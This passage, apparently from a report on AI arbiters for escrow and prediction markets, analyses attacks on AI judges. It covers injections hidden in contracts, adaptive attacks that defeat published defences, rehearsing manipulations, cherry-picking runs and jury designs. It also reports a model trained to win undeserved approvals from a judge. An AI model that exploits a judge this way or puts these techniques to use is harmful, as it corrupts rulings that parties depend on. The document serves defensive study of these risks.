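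A detection filter reads each submission before the AI judge does and blocks any that seem to contain an injection. General-purpose filters perform badly on legal documents. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026) tested 11 of them on 1,193 commercial contracts. Two filters flagged more than 90% of the clean contracts in one collection and all of them in the other. Another flagged no clean contracts, but it could not tell an altered contract from the original any better than chance. Contracts are full of phrases such as "notwithstanding any other provision", which are commands to the parties and so resemble injected commands.

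Filters sometimes caught an injection on its own but missed it inside a page of contract text. In the worst case, a filter flagged only 2% of the contracts containing injections it had caught in isolation. The filters also caught almost no text in which the author falsely claimed authority.

General-purpose models did much better when Heimann and colleagues asked them whom an instruction addressed and what it would do. Claude Opus 4.8 raised no false alarms and always rated the altered contract as more suspicious than the original. The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged up to 5% of clean contracts and more than 80% of those containing a harmless instruction to an AI reader. When Opus checked only the contracts that Haiku had flagged, the pair caught 90% of the injections with no false alarms, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus alone. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* likewise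 found that using a language model as the detector balanced security and usefulness well, though it required one extra model call per answer. Heimann and colleagues work for Ivo AI and planted the injections themselves. They measured whether a detector noticed the planted text, not whether the text would have changed a ruling.

False alarms matter because attacks may be rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 submissions contain an injection. A filter that catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 5% of honest submissions would block 9 attacks and about 50 honest submissions.

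Paraphrasing replaces the submission with another model's restatement. This can break an attack that depends on exact words or unusual characters, but an attack that works through its meaning may survive. The paraphrasing model also reads the original, so it can be attacked too. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a simpler form of cleaning worked much better for one judge than for another. Removing every string with special symbols or telltale words cut the success rate against Omni-Judge from 30.4% to 1.4%, but only from 98.3% to 94.5% against Qwen3-30B, because ordinary words misled that model too.

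Developers can also train the judge on known attacks. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 answers, kept only the empty opening sentence of each and labelled them as wrong. They added these to 160,000 ordinary examples and retrained the judges, which then accepted almost none of the ten empty replies and still agreed closely with human graders.

In the last design, one model extracts facts from the evidence, and a second model rules on those facts alone. The first model might answer ten yes-or-no questions about the website on a form. Instructions in the developer's report then cannot reach the second model. The operator could also test the second model's ruling on all 1,024 possible forms in advance, for about 205 dollars at 20 cents each. But the attacker can still mislead the first model, and one false "yes" about the checkout may decide the case. If the form has space for free text, an instruction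 could pass through it. Like a restricted submission form, this design mainly suits clauses that depend on simple facts.

### When attackers adapt to the defence

A defence may stop every attack its developers try and still fail against someone who studies it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. Their automated attacks generate candidate texts, score the model's responses, and use the most promising texts to produce the next batch. The researchers also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants.

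Reported attack success rates against most of the defences had been near zero. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching held the success rate of attacks from a standard collection to as low as 1%, and MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, held it to 2%. Adaptive attacks succeeded against all three almost every time.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
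|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching | Mark or repeat the trusted instructions | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a different task and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

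Many successful texts contained nothing that looked like an attack. Some presented the harmful action as a routine step that the model had to complete before the user's task, so repeating the user's task did not work as a defense. The filters could not have caught these texts without also blocking many harmless ones. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

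This study did not test arbitration. Many of its injection tests tried to make an AI assistant take a specific action, such as inviting an outsider to a company's chat system. Someone attacking an AI arbiter needs only the word "release", which may be easier to obtain because it is a normal output. However, the automated attacks had generous feedback. Against the filters, they received a confidence score after each attempt, whereas an arbiter could return only one word. Human contestants had limited feedback and together still succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected subset.

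Later attempts to train judges against attacks have had more encouraging results, though only for particular models. Li and colleagues tested their larger collection of strings on the judge that Zhao and colleagues had retrained. The original ten replies had almost never worked on it, but at least one string from the larger collection worked on 2% to 10% of questions, depending on the test set. Li and colleagues then retrained Omni-Judge on their own strings. A random selection did not protect it against strings from other model families, which still succeeded about 32% of the time, but a selection balanced across nine types of string lowered the rate to 10.0%. When they searched again and found 3,954 new strings, the rate rose only to 12.3%.

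They also trained a second model against the judge, rewarding it whenever the judge approved its answer, so it could learn to exploit the judge without being shown an attack. With the original Qwen3-30B judge, the model won undeserved approvals in 5 of 10 training runs on one set of mathematics problems and 3 of 10 on another. With the retrained judge, this happened in none of the 20 runs. But the exploitation continued when the researchers used a different judge or a different trainee model, so an operator would have to repeat the exercise with their own arbiter and kind of dispute.

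### A low rate over many tries

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula used earlier for query limits. At a 1% success rate, 200 attempts have about an 87% chance of producing at least one success. The table compares the 1% rate with the lowest and highest rates that Subramanian measured for the Claude and GPT models.

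| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 4% | 18% | 55% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 2.3% | 21% | 69% | 99% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. Subramanian's 0.4% is an average over many cases, so it does not show how often repeated attempts on one case would succeed. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance in a tenth of disputes and no chance in the rest, for an average of 1%. After 200 attempts, the attacker would win nearly all of the vulnerable disputes, so his overall chance would be about 10%, instead of the 87% expected if attempts were independent. The strings in Li and colleagues' pools also overlap somewhat in the questions they work on. If ten strings each had an independent 30.3% success rate, at least one would work on 97% of questions. For Qwen2.5-7B on one test set, at least one string in the pool worked on only 79%.

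Learning from each failure, as in the adaptive attacks, has the opposite effect, but it may take many attempts. Nasr and colleagues note that one standard method, which uses the model's weights, makes 512 queries in each of 500 steps to produce a string of 20 tokens. At 20 cents each, those 256,000 queries would cost about 51,000 dollars, though they would cost far less on the attacker's own copy of a small model.

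It also matters whether the attacker can rehearse. In the website escrow, one live attempt with a 0.4% chance of success would lose the developer about 6,600 dollars on average, given the earlier figures of 5,000 dollars for preparation and a 2,000-dollar bond. If he can rehearse, he pays the bond only for the version he finally submits. He can do this even if the weights are secret, as long as the arbiter is a commercial model that anyone can query and its instructions are public. At 0.4% per independent attempt, he would need 250 trials on average to find a version that works, which would cost 50 dollars at 20 cents each.

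## Fixing the model and the prompt before a dispute

To rehearse an attack on a commercial model, an attacker has to know which model will decide and what instructions it will receive. One proposal for AI-settled betting markets is to publish both before the first trade, so that nobody can change either once money is at stake. Honest traders would then know how their bets would be settled, but attackers could also practise on the same model with the same instructions.

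### The a16z crypto proposal

*How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, an a16z crypto essay by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall, proposes that the creator of a market name an exact version of a model, write the exact prompt and list the sources the model may consult. The creator then records a cryptographic commitment to these choices on the blockchain. Traders can inspect the choices and stay away if they dislike them. When the market closes, the named model runs with the recorded prompt, and its answer decides who gets paid. ForkLog's *AI Can Democratise Prediction Markets* (2026) links the proposal to a post of 22 January 2026.

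Hall argues that fixing the model and prompt before a dispute prevents rule changes and discretionary rulings after trading has begun. The model also has no stake in the result, and traders can study its faults in advance. He sees the same need in credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults. Committees of large market participants decide whether a default has occurred, and critics have accused them of secrecy, conflicts of interest and inconsistent rulings.

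Two of his examples also show that committing to a prompt early does little to fix a badly chosen rule. A market on when a US government shutdown would end relied on the website of the Office of Personnel Management. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the website did not change until the 13th, so traders who had correctly predicted the 12th lost. A model with a committed prompt would have read the same website and given the same answer. Another market, with more than six million dollars in trading, was on Venezuela's presidential election. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. A fixed prompt could have specified whether official results or credible reporting counted, but only if its author had foreseen that they might conflict.

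Besides the risk of corrupted sources or training data, Hall admits that models misread articles, invent facts and apply criteria inconsistently. If every market used a different model and prompt, traders would struggle to compare markets and would spread their money thinly across them. He recommends starting with low-stakes contracts and leaving people to decide which models to trust and how to handle obviously wrong answers.

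The publisher, a16z crypto, has a financial interest in the subject. It is part of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and *What happens when markets become computers?* mentions a16z crypto's investment in Kalshi, a prediction market company. Hall works with a16z crypto's research lab and advises technology companies and blockchain protocols. His argument may still be right, but the essay doesn't test how often such a judge rules correctly.

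### Whether a judge need only be predictable

Hall argues that traders can allow for the model's mistakes. "The model doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable," he writes. The argument assumes that traders can learn the model's faults before they bet, and that a known fault changes the price without cheating anyone.

Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, and the model wrongly answers "yes" in 20% of the cases where it does not happen. A "yes" share that pays one dollar is worth 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20, or 44 cents. A trader who pays 44 cents breaks even on average, but the price no longer matches the event's 30% chance. Hall himself complains that under bad settlement rules, prices mix the probability of an outcome with guesses about how the mechanism will rule.

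The larger problem is that a party may be able to trigger the fault. If a trader learns how to make the model answer "yes" whenever he likes, the share is worth nearly a dollar to him while others still sell it for 44 cents.

In the website escrow, suppose the model approves 20% of faulty sites and the client expects 5% of developers to deliver one. If a faulty site is worthless, his expected loss is 1% of the 100,000-dollar price, so he can protect himself by paying 1,000 dollars less. But if one developer in five learns what triggers approval and delivers a worthless site on purpose, the expected loss rises to almost 21,000 dollars. A discount that large would drive honest developers away, so the client could no longer protect himself by paying less.

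Publication also helps the client, who can add a clause that rules out a fault he knows about. Whoever studies the model more has the advantage, and that will usually be the party that brings many contracts before it.

### Why the same inputs can give different rulings

A judge is predictable in Hall's sense only if it gives the same ruling when rerun. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets*, a reply to his essay, objects that the losing side could rerun the same prompt on the same model and get the opposite answer.

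A language model writes one token at a time. Its "temperature" setting controls how randomly it chooses each token, and at zero it should always choose the most likely one. The same input should then always produce the same text, but it may not, because rounding makes the result of a long sum depend slightly on the order of the additions, which can vary between runs.

A company that hosts a model processes requests from many customers in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the software groups these sums. A customer cannot see or control what else is in the batch. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes research by the company Thinking Machines Lab that identifies varying server load as the main cause. Bankless instead points to the order in which parallel calculations happen to finish, an explanation that Thinking Machines Lab rejected. Either way, a tiny difference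 can decide which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and that choice affects everything it writes afterwards.

A developer on the Ethereum Magicians forum used a model to decide whether work delivered under a contract was acceptable. He fixed the model version and set the temperature to zero, but about 4% of verdicts still changed when he repeated the run. The changes were concentrated in cases where the work half met a requirement, which he considered the only cases that ever reach a dispute. This is one developer's recollection, without published data, but controlled studies have found similar rates.

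Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four AI models judge the same pairs of answers ten times each, with the model version fixed and the temperature at zero. The chance that two runs disagreed ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one test set. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of difficult prompts, it was 4.9%. Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of those comparisons, but on the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. All four models ran on a single cloud platform, and newer models may behave differently.

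The average rate understates the problem for an arbiter because people dispute the close cases. Among 1,000 contracts with Gemini's pattern, 125 would be unstable and 875 stable. If half of the unstable cases and 5% of the stable ones led to disputes, unstable cases would make up 59% of the disputes, and two runs would disagree in about 23% of all disputes.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested two small OpenAI models on 29 pairs of good answers. At temperature zero, one model departed from its usual verdict in 2.8% of runs and the other in 7.9%. At the default temperature of one, both did so in close to 14% of runs. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero but as little as 70% of the time at one.

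Hard legal questions produced much more variation in older models. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, drew 500 questions from US appeals on which the judges had split, and asked each model every question 20 times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 named different winners on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. These percentages are high partly because a question counted even if only one of the 20 answers differed. A legal expert compared some of the opposing answers and found no unsound analysis. The answers gave different weight to the same arguments, so in such a case neither ruling is clearly a false verdict.

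Running the model several times and taking the majority answer removes occasional slips but helps much less in close cases. If a model returns "release" 55% of the time, the majority of five runs will be "release" only 59% of the time. Yagubyan found that 11 runs at the default temperature were enough, on average, to match the majority of 50 runs with 95% probability. On the less stable half of the questions, even 50 runs were not enough.

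### The Procedure Manifests draft

*RFC*, the forum thread in which the developer reported his 4%, proposes a fuller commitment for escrow between software agents. Before work begins, the parties sign a "procedure manifest" that fixes how an AI judge will handle any dispute. It contains:

- a rubric that divides the agreement into requirements the judge can check one by one
- the judging models, the exact prompts, the number of runs and the rule for combining the results
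- the evidence each party may submit, with its format, its sources and any conversion it goes through
- a default rule that decides who wins if the answer is unclear
- the remedy, meaning who gets how much money after each possible result

Software checks the manifest when the parties sign, and a contract with gaps cannot use the procedure. The parties can also run the judge themselves before starting a dispute. The draft's author hopes most disagreements will end there, because both sides will see how the judge is likely to rule.

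In one of the draft's examples, a website delivery, three models each judge every requirement five times at temperature zero and return "pass" or "fail" with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The majority of a model's five runs becomes its verdict, and the majority of the three models decides the requirement. The five requirements carry 25, 20, 25, 20 and 10 points, and the developer needs 80 points to be paid. If confidence falls below 0.7, the default rule favours the client.

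### One set of outputs and two remedies

A forum member called chugarchugarr showed that this apparently complete procedure could release or refund the money on identical outputs. He supposed that the site passed the other four requirements and that the models returned these results on the first one:

| Model | Five runs, with confidence | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| A | Pass 0.99, pass 0.99, pass 0.69, fail 0.69, fail 0.69 | Pass |
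| B | Pass 0.99 in every run | Pass |
| C | Fail 0.99 in every run | Fail |

The draft had no rule for combining A's five confidence scores into the one number that the software compares with 0.7. If the software uses the mean, the result is (0.99 + 0.99 + 0.69 + 0.69 + 0.69) / 5 = 0.81, which is above the threshold. A's "pass" then counts, the requirement passes by two models to one, and the developer scores 100 points and receives the money. If the software uses the median, the middle score when they are in order, the result is 0.69, which is below the threshold. The default rule then decides the requirement in the client's favor, and the developer scores 75 points and receives nothing.

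This result does not depend on unstable models, because every output stays the same. A programmer implementing the procedure must choose between the mean and the median, perhaps without realising that the choice could decide a dispute. If he could change the software after seeing the outputs, he could choose the winner.

The author accepted the objection and published version 0.0.2 on 14 September 2026. Confidence scores no longer affect the result and serve only as background evidence. The developer with the 4% figure had given another reason to drop them, since his judge reported 0.9 confidence on items that changed in the next run. Each manifest must now state how many of a model's runs may dissent, and all the models must agree. If they do not, the requirement counts as unresolved and the party with the burden of proof loses on that point. The author also supplied a program that replays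 recorded outputs, so anyone can check whether two implementations reach the same remedy.

In the example above, C's "fail" now leaves the requirement unresolved under any method of combining the scores. If the developer has the burden of proof, the client gets a refund. This closes the gap but makes the default rule far more valuable to the client, who can now win by confusing one judge instead of convincing most of them that the checkout is broken. Honest developers would also lose more often. If each model wrongly fails a sound checkout 5% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of the three will do so 14% of the time. The author advises parties to negotiate the burden of proof as carefully as the price.

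### Submitting only the favourable runs

Another forum member, SergeevDmitry, asked what would stop the person running the judge from running it 20 times and submitting the best five results. Each result would be authentic and the combination would follow the manifest exactly, so a proof of execution would not expose the selection.

The table shows how much the selection helps a developer whose site might fail, assuming each run is independent. The "majority" columns require at least three "release" results out of five, and the "unanimous" columns require all five.

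| Chance of "release" in one run | Majority, five honest runs | Majority, best five of 20 | Unanimous, five honest runs | Unanimous, best five of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 32% | 0.001% | 4% |
| 40% | 32% | 99.6% | 1% | 95% |

At 20 cents a run, the 15 extra attempts cost three dollars. Unanimity makes little difference in a close case. Anyone who controls which results reach the contract can cheat this way without adversarial input.

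The forum's proposed remedy is to number the authorised runs before any results exist. Software would derive an identifier for each run from the manifest, the dispute, the requirement, the model and the run's position in the sequence. A result would count only if it carried an unused identifier.

The numbering scheme is not enough if the company hosting the model will sign two different results for the same identifier, because the person running the judge can then submit whichever he prefers. The company would have to reject a second request for the same identifier and keep a record that others can check. Without that record, the person could hide an unfavourable result and report that the connection had failed. He must also be unable to open a new dispute over the same work, since that would give him new identifiers. The author invited comments on the scheme but left it out of version 0.0.2.

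A model that always produces the same output for the same input would make reruns pointless. Bankless reports that the company EigenAI claims identical results in 10,000 test runs, using one type of graphics processor and its own mathematical software. A forum member said that another method, which keeps the order of the sums fixed whatever the batch size, reduces a server's throughput by 34% to 60% or more. Reproducibility also makes an attacker's rehearsals more reliable, a drawback already mentioned in connection with secret models.

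### Choosing the model that favours one side

A party who can choose the AI judge may not need to manipulate it. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes an experiment on 99 customer disputes from Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, over matters such as unauthorised withdrawals and card charges. The disputes came from claims that Lemon sends to Kleros, a service in which randomly selected members of the public act as jurors. The researchers gave AI models the same instructions and decision rules as the jurors.

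| Model | Rulings for the customer | Rulings for the company |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 |

The two Claude versions disagreed on 11 cases, and in ten of them the newer version's ruling was more favourable to the company. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs, but if each had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as lopsided as ten to one would occur only about 1.2% of the time. The models' reasoning also points to a real difference. In one case, a customer disputed a charge of about 60 dollars on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and Lemon produced no evidence that he had authorised it. The older version ruled for the customer. The newer one also found Lemon's defence weak, but held that the customer had not proved his claim.

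The article does not establish which model was right. Opus 4.7 came closer than ChatGPT to the human jurors' rulings, but the jurors may also have made mistakes. All three authors hold positions at Kleros, which has an interest in showing that a single AI judge is unreliable. Their figures still show how much the choice of model could be worth to the company in these disputes. It wins nine more of the 99 disputes with Opus 4.8 than with Opus 4.7. At 60 dollars each, that would save it about 545,000 dollars over 100,000 disputes.

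A company can run its old disputes through several models and name the most favourable one in its terms. Committing to that model in advance would not protect the customer. Hall suggests that a trader who dislikes the judge should not trade, which is reasonable for a bet but less realistic for someone who wants a bank card and has never seen how the models ruled on other customers' claims.

### When the named model disappears

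A commitment to a hosted model lasts only as long as the company offers that model. The developer who reported the 4% warned that a model might be withdrawn within nine months, while the contract was still in force, leaving the parties with no arbiter or with a replacement they weren't told about. Ayyagari lost a planned comparison when the cloud platform withdrew an older Gemini model during the study.

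Version 0.0.2 of the manifest draft requires the parties to agree in advance on a list of fallbacks. But they may have to name a successor that does not exist yet, so they cannot test it. Had Opus 4.7 been the judge in a long-term contract with "the next version" as its fallback, a company in Lemon's position would have gained by delaying a dispute until the next version took over. The contract could prevent this by keeping whichever model is the judge on the day a party files the dispute, provided the company hosting the model keeps it available long enough to rule. If the model is open, the parties can keep their own copy indefinitely, but anyone who wants to attack it can keep one too.

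### Work made to pass the rubric

A published rubric also lets the developer design the work around the checks. Suppose the judge must check whether a test purchase succeeds, the home page loads within two seconds and the site uses the brand's colours. The developer could build a checkout that accepts only common test cards, strip down the home page while leaving the product pages slow, and apply the right colours to an ugly layout. The judge would correctly mark every check as passed, but the client's shop could not take payments from real customers.

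This differs from an adversarial input because the judge has not misread anything. Whether the ruling is a false verdict depends on what the parties agreed. If they agreed that the rubric was the whole test, release is the correct ruling on a bad contract. If they also agreed that the site must have "a working checkout", the ruling is false because the rubric omits part of what they promised.

Adding up points creates another loophole. In the draft's example, a developer who needs 80 points out of 100 can ignore any one requirement worth 20. If the design clause is worth 20, he can skip the design and still collect the full price. The client can prevent this by making the essential requirements compulsory.

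He could also keep some of the checks secret. A neutral tester could write a list of purchases to try, publish its hash when the parties sign, and reveal the list after delivery. The developer would know that the tester would try real cards, but not which ones. But the developer couldn't run the complete test before handing over the site, which is one of the main reasons an honest developer would want a manifest.

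### A complete procedure can still be wrong

The manifest draft now claims only that a contract satisfying its rules has a complete procedure that software can carry out, not that the procedure is fair or correct. A dispute protocol that an individual contributor submitted to the IETF, the internet standards body, makes a similar distinction. Under the protocol, cryptographic evidence can show that a software agent took certain actions, but whether those actions fulfilled the customer's request is judged separately, against criteria agreed in advance.

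Consistent rulings do not prove that the judge has read those criteria correctly. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 AI models graded the same 15 answers from a Thai bar exam. On some answers the grading rule had two defensible readings, and two examiners adopted one while the third adopted the other. The grades of 22 models fell in or near the majority's range, and no model reproduced the third examiner's reading. A party whose case depended on that reading would lose under any of these models, however many times they ran, and the other side could learn this before signing.

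The wording of the prompt can have the same effect. Yagubyan wrote two versions of a judging prompt with the same meaning and tried them on ten questions with two models. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 comparisons. Once the parties have committed to one version, neither can switch to the other, but whoever proposed it may already have tested both. A client could also test different wordings before locking up the 100,000 dollars. Running ten hypothetical disputes five times with each of four wordings would cost 40 dollars at 20 cents a run.

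## Whether a jury of models is harder to fool than one

A party who knows which model will judge his case can practise on that model until he finds a manipulation that works. To make this harder, GenLayer gives each dispute to several validators, network participants who each run an AI model, and the majority decides. The developer in the website escrow would then have to mislead at least three models out of five, without knowing in advance which five.

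### How the jury reaches a ruling

GenLayer sets out the procedure in its documentation, and GenLayer's *Optimistic Democracy* (2025) adds detail. A dispute over the checkout would go as follows:

1. The network picks five validators at random, using a lottery whose result anyone can check, and makes one of them the leader.
2. The leader's model reads the specification and the evidence, and the leader proposes a ruling, say "release".
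3. The other four run their own models on the same dispute, compare the result with the leader's and submit encrypted votes.
4. The validators reveal their votes. If a majority agrees with the leader, the network accepts the ruling. If not, a new leader usually makes another proposal.
5. For a limited time, anyone can post a bond and appeal. Forbes gives the period as 30 minutes.
6. If nobody appeals, the ruling becomes final and the contract pays.

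Two models rarely write identical text, so whoever writes the contract defines when two answers count as the same. The contract writer can also save fees by switching off the comparison and accepting the leader's output, but then a single model decides the dispute. A client who expects a jury should check this setting before signing.

GenLayer's *Appeals Process* describes how new validators first decide whether an appealed ruling needs another look. If they decide it does, a new leader proposes a ruling, and the old and new validators vote on it together. The panel roughly doubles with each further appeal. An appellant who wins gets back one and a half times the bond, and one who loses forfeits all of it, according to the notes to GenLayer's fee simulator.

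Published jury sizes for GenLayer differ because they refer to different votes. In the GenLayer simulator, seven new validators vote on the first appeal, and a panel of 11 then votes on the new ruling. Forbes mentions only the growth from five to 11. Later panels have 23, 47 and 95 members, continuing up to 1,000. GenLayer allows at most 1,000 active validators at once, so a jury of 1,000 is the same as a jury of "all validators" on a full network. On a smaller network, the jury would stop growing sooner.

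### What is running in 2026

Internet Court, the dispute service built on this network, was still in beta testing when Forbes described it in July 2026. A public version was due later that year, along with a token to attract more validators. GenLayer's roadmap lists three test networks and a final security audit before the main network opens. The second test network, Bradbury, is meant for research on how the models behave. GenLayer's *Testnet Asimov* scheduled Bradbury for the third quarter of 2025, but the company announced it only in January 2026. The main network had not opened by July 2026, and no launch is known since.

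Albert Castellana, the chief executive of GenLayer Labs, told Forbes that the network handles about 350,000 transactions a day and 20,000 to 25,000 decisions. The figures are compatible if one transaction in 14 to 18 needs a decision. They are the company's own count, and they do not show how many decisions settled a dispute between two parties with money at stake. Pulzo's *Nace Internet Court* describes Internet Court as an open standard under which Kleros and UMA can also resolve disputes. If that is correct, the figures do not measure Internet Court as a whole.

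### Condorcet's theorem

GenLayer bases its design on a theorem that the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet formulated in 1785. The theorem applies to a group that chooses between a right and a wrong answer by majority vote. If the members make their mistakes independently and each has the same chance of being right, above one half, then a larger group is more likely to be right, and its risk of error approaches zero as it grows. If each member's chance is below one half, a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

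GenLayer claims in its documentation that a group of independent reasoners is more likely to be right than "any individual". The theorem does not prove this, because it assumes members of equal ability, and in a real group one member may be much better than the rest. The company's *Making AI on the Blockchain Safe* stated the claim more carefully, adding that the judges must be independent and sufficiently correct.

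For an attacker, the theorem works as follows. Let *p* be the chance that his submission fools any one model. If the models err independently, his chance of winning a majority of *n* models is the sum, over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, of:

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* models out of *n*.

| Chance of fooling each model | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 23 |
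|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.8% | 1.2% | 0.06% |
| 40% | 32% | 25% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 75% | 84% |

Adding two models to a panel of five can change the result only if the five split three to two. An attack that fooled two of the five now succeeds if it also fools both new models, and one that fooled three now fails if it fools neither. If the attack fools each model independently with probability *p*, the larger panel changes its chance of success by 10*p*³(1 − *p*)³(2*p* − 1). This is positive whenever *p* is above one half, so an appeal to a larger panel then helps the attacker.

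The relevant *p* is each model's probability of error on the submission before the jury, which can exceed one half even if the model rarely errs in honest disputes.

### What independence is worth

If the models are strong and fail independently, a jury makes an attack far more expensive. In the earlier rehearsal against one commercial model, each version of a submission had a 0.4% chance of working, and the search cost the developer about 50 dollars. With five such models, only about one version in 1.6 million would fool three or more. At 20 cents a run, he would spend about 60 cents on each failed version if he dropped it as soon as three models had rejected it. The whole search would cost nearly a million dollars, ten times what the website escrow holds.

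If one version in 10,000 fools all five models for the same reason, an attacker would expect to spend about 6,000 dollars finding it. The jury's value therefore depends almost entirely on how often its models fail together.

Shared failures also limit what a larger jury can do. Suppose one attack in ten fools every model, and each of the others has an 11% chance against any given model, independently. A test on a single model would show a success rate of 20%, exactly as in the first row of the table above. The juries would perform very differently:

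| Panel | All failures independent | One attack in ten fools every model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 model | 20% | 20% |
| 5 models | 5.8% | 11% |
| 11 models | 1.2% | 10% |

In the right-hand column, no jury of any size brings the risk below 10%. An operator who has tested the models only individually cannot tell which column applies.

### How often models fail together

Experiments on AI judges give a rough idea of how often an attack that fools one model also fools another. Maloyan and Namiot's attacks carried over between open models more than half the time, and above half, a larger jury helps the attacker. At 60%, an attack would win a majority of five open models 68% of the time if the models failed independently. Against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the attacks carried over roughly 30% of the time. On the same assumption, at that rate an attack would win a majority of five 16% of the time and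 a majority of 11 about 8% of the time. These were older models, and the attacker had tuned the text to only one model. Someone preparing for a jury would tune it to several at once.

A mixed jury is harder to assess, but Zhao and colleagues' results for empty replies allow an estimate. Suppose the jury consisted of Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted such replies more than half the time, GPT-4o, which accepted 10%, and o1 and Claude 4, which accepted almost none. If the five failed independently, a majority would accept an empty reply about 4% of the time. If any reply that fools a stronger model also fools every weaker one, the rate would be 10%, because the result would depend on GPT-4o, the middle of the five. Both rates are well below 26%, the average for the five models individually, but o1 or Claude 4 alone would have done better than the jury.

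Ordinary mistakes overlap as well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models also tended to make similar errors when different companies had built them. Models can also interpret a legal rule the same way. In the Thai bar exam study, no model adopted the minority reading of the grading rule, so even a jury of 1,000 would not have helped a party who relied on that reading.

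Lindsay Lin, chief operating officer of the crypto investment firm Dragonfly, made the same objection to Forbes, saying that many language models share training data and patterns of error, while people are usually more independent. That is an opinion, and UMA's voters, with their concentrated holdings and side bets, show that people can also fail together. *Optimistic Democracy* claims that the likelihood of fooling several models "drops dramatically" when they run independently. The arithmetic supports this if the models also fail independently, but GenLayer offers no measurement of how independently its validators fail.

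### Appealing to more of the same models

A jury is more likely to be fooled on appeal than in the first ruling, because clients appeal after a ruling has gone against them. In the example where one attack in ten fools every model, a jury of five issues a false verdict in 11% of attacks, and about 91% of those verdicts come from the attacks that fool every model. A client who appeals against a false verdict will therefore lose again about 91% of the time, because the new validators read the same submission with models that have the same weakness.

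A party whose appeal fails loses his bond. If the dispute is over 500 dollars and an appeal has a 9.4% chance of success, appealing is worthwhile only if the bond is below about 55 dollars. A bystander with no stake in the escrow gains half the bond if he wins and loses all of it if he doesn't, so appealing is worthwhile only if he is at least two-thirds sure of winning. The reward may attract people who look for careless rulings, but it gives them little reason to challenge a mistake that most models would repeat.

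The developer may also appeal. If his submission fools each model with probability 0.6 and the first jury refuses it, a fresh panel of seven will side with him 71% of the time. An appeal protects the client better when it adds something the first jury lacked, such as a person who tries the checkout.

### Random selection and who gets selected

Random selection makes it hard to bribe or hack particular validators in advance. It does much less against a misleading submission, which reaches whichever validators the network selects. Guaranteeing that the five validators run five different models would help. Forbes' account suggests that they do, with Claude, GPT and Gemini as examples, but GenLayer's *GenVM Configuration*, the setup guide for validators, lets each validator use any model, and the published selection rule depends only on their stakes. If 60% of validators ran the same model, that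 model would hold a majority on 68% of five-member panels.

Cost may lead validators to use the same few models. The guide lists free credits from three suppliers. One, Comput3, offers versions of Llama, Hermes and Qwen, and Hermes 3 is a modified Llama. GenLayer also announced free credits from Aleph Cloud for every validator on its test networks. These offers make it cheap to join and experiment, but an attacker can also use them to learn which models to practise on.

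A large holder can get around GenLayer's rule for weighting stakes by splitting its stake among many validators. Each validator needs at least 42,000 GEN, the network's token, and its chance of selection depends on the square root of its stake. GenLayer presents this as a protection against large holders, because doubling a stake raises its weight by only 41%. Suppose 300 other validators each stake four times the minimum and an attacker owns 6.3 million GEN, or 11% of the total. As a single validator, he has 2% of the weight and can fill only one seat on a panel. As 150 validators with the minimum stake, he has 20% of the weight and would hold a majority on about 6% of five-member panels without misleading any model. He would have to run 150 nodes, but they could all use the same model or no model at all.

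### Different filters for different validators

Greyboxing is GenLayer's name for letting each validator change the input before its model reads it. In 2024, GenLayer described a filter that paraphrases the text, divides it into tokens differently and looks for improbable strings of characters. Each validator was supposed to use different settings, so that a submission tuned to fool one would fail with another.

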